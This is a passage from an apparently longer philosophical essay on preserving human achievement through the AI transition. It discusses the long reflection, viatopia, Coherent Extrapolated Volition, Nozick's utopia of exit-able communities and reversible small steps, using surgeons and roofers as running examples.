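Philosophers have disagreed for so long about whether achievement is good in itself that a two-year pause would probably not settle the question. Some writers have therefore looked for a way to go through the transition to advanced AI without answering it first. They would let people take reversible steps, put off irreversible ones, and find out what they value along the way.

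### The long reflection

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which Overcoming Bias' *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* quotes at length, divides the future into three stages. People first secure their survival by lowering the risk of extinction or a similar disaster and keeping it low. They then take as long as they need to work out what they want, a stage that Ord and MacAskill call the long reflection. In the third stage, they try to build the best future they can. They avoid bold steps that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, until they are fairly sure what they are aiming at.

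Ord thought the reflection might take centuries or more. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he thought was almost nothing for a civilisation that might last for billions of years. If it lasted for one billion, the same share of an 80-year life would be about seven hours. But someone who spends seven hours choosing a career lives to pursue it, while about 400 generations would live and die during the debate unless somebody cured ageing in the meantime.

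The effect on achievement would depend on which machines people had by then. In a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says he pictured the reflection taking place before anyone built superintelligence, with the help of narrower and safer tools such as Wikipedia and theorem provers. A good enough theorem prover might solve Chu's problem even then, but surgery and most other work would still need people.

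MacAskill's 2018 version assumed much more powerful technology. AI systems might already run the economy, and they could give people moral arguments and even new moral experiences. People would still make the final judgement about right and wrong, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what was right and then do it.

Leaving the choice of values open would reserve one difficult and important task for people. But with ten billion people debating, hardly anyone would make a difference to the result, and a nurse who only wanted to be useful might not care for moral philosophy. The debaters would also have a reason never to finish if this was the last work anyone needed from them. Felix Stocker, a critic of the idea, asks why people who could work on such a project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

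The economist Robin Hanson, who writes Overcoming Bias, points out that many small choices can add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war, and he thinks that control would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a world in which only the debate changed. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever.

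Ord replies that this is a straw man. He and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy. In his book he also wants as few binding international rules as possible, just enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

This answers most of Hanson's objection, but achievement could disappear through the ordinary changes that Ord would allow. Human surgery, for example, could end without anyone deciding to abolish it. One hospital buys a surgical machine, then the others do, students choose different careers, and forty years later nobody is left to teach surgery. Letting this happen during the reflection would settle the question about achievement by default, but forbidding it everywhere would require something like the government that Hanson fears.

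EA Forum's *Long reflection* raises another objection, that people can't neatly separate securing their survival from deciding what they want. If survival required an AI system to police every laboratory forever, people would have made one of their biggest choices before they began to debate what they value.

Dai doubts that lack of time is people's main problem. He thinks they are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate. He also says much of what they want is status. Ord is sympathetic and regards fixing these flaws as part of the reflection. The flaws matter a lot here because people competing for status would find it hard to tell whether they valued achievement for any other reason.

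### A way station instead of a utopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill later recommended aiming for an in-between state he calls viatopia, in which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody can yet say what that future would be. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take.

He contrasts it with aiming straight for an ideal society, since many of the ideals of earlier generations now look dreadful. He also thinks it isn't enough to fix the most urgent problem and then the next. During the transition many huge problems will arrive at once, and people will have to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down and become wiser first.

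MacAskill looks for things that would help a society whatever it later decided to aim for, much as a good education helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do with her life. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep many futures possible and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he compared this approach to the US Constitutional Convention, because it would fix a way of making decisions rather than a particular outcome. He wants power to stay widely distributed, partly because people tend to reconsider their values when others can argue with them, and few people would argue with a dictator.

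Such a society could keep its medical schools open, leave its children's desires alone and try out different mixtures of human and machine work. Hedonists and perfectionists can both use material abundance, but producing it with machines also makes human effort unnecessary. A surgeon there could still choose to practise surgery, but her patients wouldn't need her to. A hardline pessimist could fairly complain that the way station had already given up what he wanted to keep.

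MacAskill could answer that a rich society can decide to do without some of its machines, but can't become rich just by deciding to if it is poor. This is a good reason to prefer abundance if people have to guess. But it assumes that giving up the machines would restore what people had lost, and it is doubtful that this would make them needed again.

It is also hard to know which institutions will help. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a blog post, warns that a space treaty signed now could be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligence. Similarly, a law passed next year to preserve human achievement might protect the wrong jobs.

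### Would reflection bring people to agree?

Leaving the choice of values open would be easiest if everyone who thought for long enough reached the same conclusion. In 2018 MacAskill hoped that well-informed people would converge if there was a correct answer, and said that if they didn't, he would become more doubtful that one existed. He and Fin Moorhouse are less hopeful in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

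People with very different views agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and a perfectionist would both want Chu to be healthy and have a comfortable income. Once she had these, the hedonist might offer her bliss and the perfectionist a hard theorem to prove, and each could think the other's offer would waste her life. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to people who have walked ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but they could be very far apart after walking a hundred miles.

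Even people who accept the same theory may want different futures. Two hedonists could disagree about which experiences are best. Bradford and Hirji both think achievement is valuable because it exercises human capacities, but disagree about whether Judith's chores added to hers, so they would have reason to design different societies for her.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if there are moral facts, people might discover them without wanting to act on them. If there aren't, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would all end up with the same values. They also doubt that most people would act on the values they would hold after more reflection. For example, someone might suspect that after years of ethical reflection she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger, but she would probably still buy her partner a birthday present.

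They put more hope in compromise. People who want an ordinary, pleasant utopia could have the Milky Way, and people with more ambitious plans could have the other galaxies. A single society can sometimes satisfy two views, for example by being both very happy and very wise. Difficult work that people love might satisfy perfectionists and partly satisfy hedonists. Providing chosen challenges, such as a mountain to climb or a skill to learn from good teachers, should also take very little of a galaxy's resources.

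It is much harder to become needed by trading. A roofer would have to find people with leaking roofs who had no better way to mend them. He could pay his neighbours to do without a machine, but then they would be doing him a favour rather than needing him.

Bargaining also has dangers. People might threaten to create something others find terrible unless they get their way, and a majority might ban activities that only a minority values. For instance, if most people came to think it reckless to attempt dangerous climbs or let humans perform surgery, they might forbid both.

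### Letting an AI work out what we want

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligence should act on a prediction of what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The prediction would also account for how people would influence one another as they developed.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend who knew where the diamond was wouldn't just hand him box A. Predicting what Fred would think about the future of humanity after years of education is much harder, but Yudkowsky regards it as the same kind of question.

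The AI would act where the predicted wishes of different people agreed, and leave options open where they didn't. It would give less weight to wishes that were unpredictable, contradictory or would make no sense to the person today. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky was revising some of these rules as he wrote, and said he might scrap the whole idea the following year.

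He would also require much less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes. The same rule would work well for achievement. An AI that thought people might come to value achievement highly would stop them from removing every child's desire to achieve, without forcing anyone to learn the violin.

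One problem is that the prediction may depend on the order in which people learn things. A commenter on Dai's post observes that everything a person learns affects how she understands what she learns next. Suppose someone first hears about the surgeon whose patients would be safer with a machine. She may conclude that wanting to be needed is selfish, and then read Bradford as making excuses for it. If she had read Bradford first, she might have seen the surgeon as a sad exception.

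The AI could test whether the order of the arguments affects the conclusion by predicting the results of many different orders, then act only on what those results had in common. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, which a superintelligence might be able to handle. If nearly all the orders led to the same view of achievement, that would be impressive. If they didn't, under Yudkowsky's rule the AI would leave the matter open, which would avoid a bad mistake but wouldn't answer the question.

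Another problem is that nobody has lived in a post-instrumental world. The same commenter imagines a teenager who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years and hates it within a month. An AI might be able to warn her, because it could learn from millions of people who have been doctors. It would have no such record of people nobody had ever needed, so its prediction of what they would want would be hard to check.

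Even a perfect prediction has a problem specific to this subject, because working out what is worth wanting is one of the hardest things people do, and if an AI does it for them, they no longer achieve it. Suppose a machine could predict, word for word, the proof that Chu would have written after three more years of thought. She still wouldn't have written it. Similarly, if an AI predicted the values she would have reached, it seems she wouldn't have worked them out herself.

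Yudkowsky would probably reply that this wrongly treats the AI as separate from people. In a 2004 mailing list message, he insisted that humanity's collective volition "is not an external thing" that a separate AI tries to satisfy. If the system worked, people would be carrying out their own decision by turning it on. This is a good answer to the complaint that a machine would impose its values on everyone. But it doesn't show that people would have done the thinking, any more than Fred would have found the diamond himself if a friend had given him the right box.

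We can't check a machine's answers about what is good the way we can check a surgical method, by counting how many patients survive. People would need to understand the machine's reasons before they could sensibly trust it, so some of the work would remain theirs. Insisting on doing that work is therefore not self-indulgent in the way that a surgeon would be if he kept operating when a machine did it better, even though a mistake about values could ruin the whole future. In MacAskill's arrangement, machines would supply arguments and people would judge them, roughly as a student works through someone else's proof. Yudkowsky's AI might arrive at something similar, because it is supposed to stop if it predicts that people would rather not have it.

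### Communities that choose their own limits

Robert Nozick would have let people live by different values. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and several dozen others, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks utopia would consist of many communities that people could join or leave, with none able to force its way of life on the others. These communities might differ in how much technology they used and in whether people devoted themselves to particular accomplishments.

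Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) quotes the thought experiment behind Nozick's framework. You imagine a world to live in, and everyone in it can do the same. Anyone who prefers a world of their own leaves yours, and people go on creating and leaving worlds. Nozick assumes that leaving costs nothing.

Nozick distinguishes two ways of finding a good society. In a design device, people think up the best society and then build it, while a filter device starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. In Nozick's filter, people try living in different communities and leave or change those they don't like. Filtering takes less knowledge at the start than design, because people can often recognise what they can't stand without being able to describe what they want.

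One valley could therefore use machines for everything, another only for medicine, and a third hardly at all, and nobody would need a theory of achievement first. But people might leave a community for reasons that have little to do with how good its way of life is. If the third valley emptied, this might show that achievement was worth less than its founders had thought, or only that most people find it hard to turn down an easier life nearby.

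A community that could drop its limits at any time would still keep much of what it wanted. Suppose a village bans roofing machines. As long as the rule holds, a family with a leak really depends on the roofer, much as teammates depend on a goalkeeper. It helps that everyone who moved there knew the rule and wanted to live that way. The village could also require a second vote five years later to confirm any vote to end the ban, so that one wet winter wouldn't be enough to end it.

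This works less well as the stakes rise. If the village surgeon loses five patients in every hundred and the machine in the next valley loses one, parents whose child has appendicitis will drive to the next valley. The village could keep its surgeon busy only by stopping them, and then people would no longer be free to leave. So a community that people are free to leave can preserve the need for roofers much better than the need for surgeons, although saving lives is the kind of work many people would most regret losing.

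Children are another difficulty because they haven't agreed to anything. A girl who grows up without machines needs to know enough about the outside world to leave if she wants to, but she would still be leaving her family and friends, whereas Nozick assumes in his thought experiment that people lose nothing by leaving. Somebody also has to stop the valley with the most powerful machines from taking over the others. This would take a power that even that valley couldn't resist, though it wouldn't require anyone to forbid all change, as Hanson fears the long reflection would.

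### Small steps and the way back

The commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* who imagined the unhappy young doctor also suggests taking small steps and seeing what happens after each before deciding on the next. Even Hanson thinks people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. For example, a government could let machines take over reading hospital scans and follow the radiologists and their patients for ten years. It would keep training a few radiologists so that it could go back if the results were bad. Patients would benefit at once, and researchers would study people's real lives rather than an afternoon with old letters.

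But researchers could easily miss the loss they were looking for. A radiologist replaced by a machine can retrain as a surgeon, and a surgeon replaced later can retrain as a teacher. As in Scripter's swaps, each step may look harmless as long as people can move into other work where they are needed. If being needed matters, much of the loss might come with the last few steps, after years of reassuring results.

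Keeping the ability to go back also has a downside. Suppose a country keeps 100 of its 1,000 surgeons in reserve, and each has to perform 50 operations a year to stay competent. If they save 95% of their patients and the machine would save 99%, 200 more people die each year than if the machine did all 5,000 operations. Training on simulators, or on operations that people and machines do equally well, could greatly reduce these deaths, but the surgeons might then be less ready than they seemed.

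Suppose too that each surgeon can train two more every ten years and nobody retires. The 100 surgeons would become 300 after ten years and 900 after twenty, so even a country that had prepared would need more than twenty years to get back to 1,000. A country that had kept no surgeons would have to start from books and films.

Some losses would be easier to reverse than others:

| What people lose | What might survive | Could they get it back? |
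|---|---|---|
| The ability to prove theorems | Textbooks, papers and old problems | Probably, but slowly if no good teachers were left |
| Surgical skill | Films, manuals and, for a while, retired surgeons | Yes, if they started while someone could still teach it |
| A dialect or a family craft | Recordings and finished objects | They could revive it, but the line from parent to child would be broken |
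| The habit of persevering at hard things | Older people who remember how | Perhaps, though children who never learned it might not see why they should |
| The chance to be first to solve a problem | Other unsolved problems | No, once someone had published the answer |
| Being needed | Work that others want a human to do | Only by giving up machines they knew to be better |

Nozick points out that memories and records let people retry a way of life they once rejected, whereas evolution can't easily recover a lost mutation. They could help people recover theorems and surgical skill, but remembering the machines would make it harder to go back to being needed, a problem Suits's utopians avoided only by forgetting. A surgeon who returned to work after the machines had gone would know that four more patients in every hundred were dying than before, and so would the patients' families.
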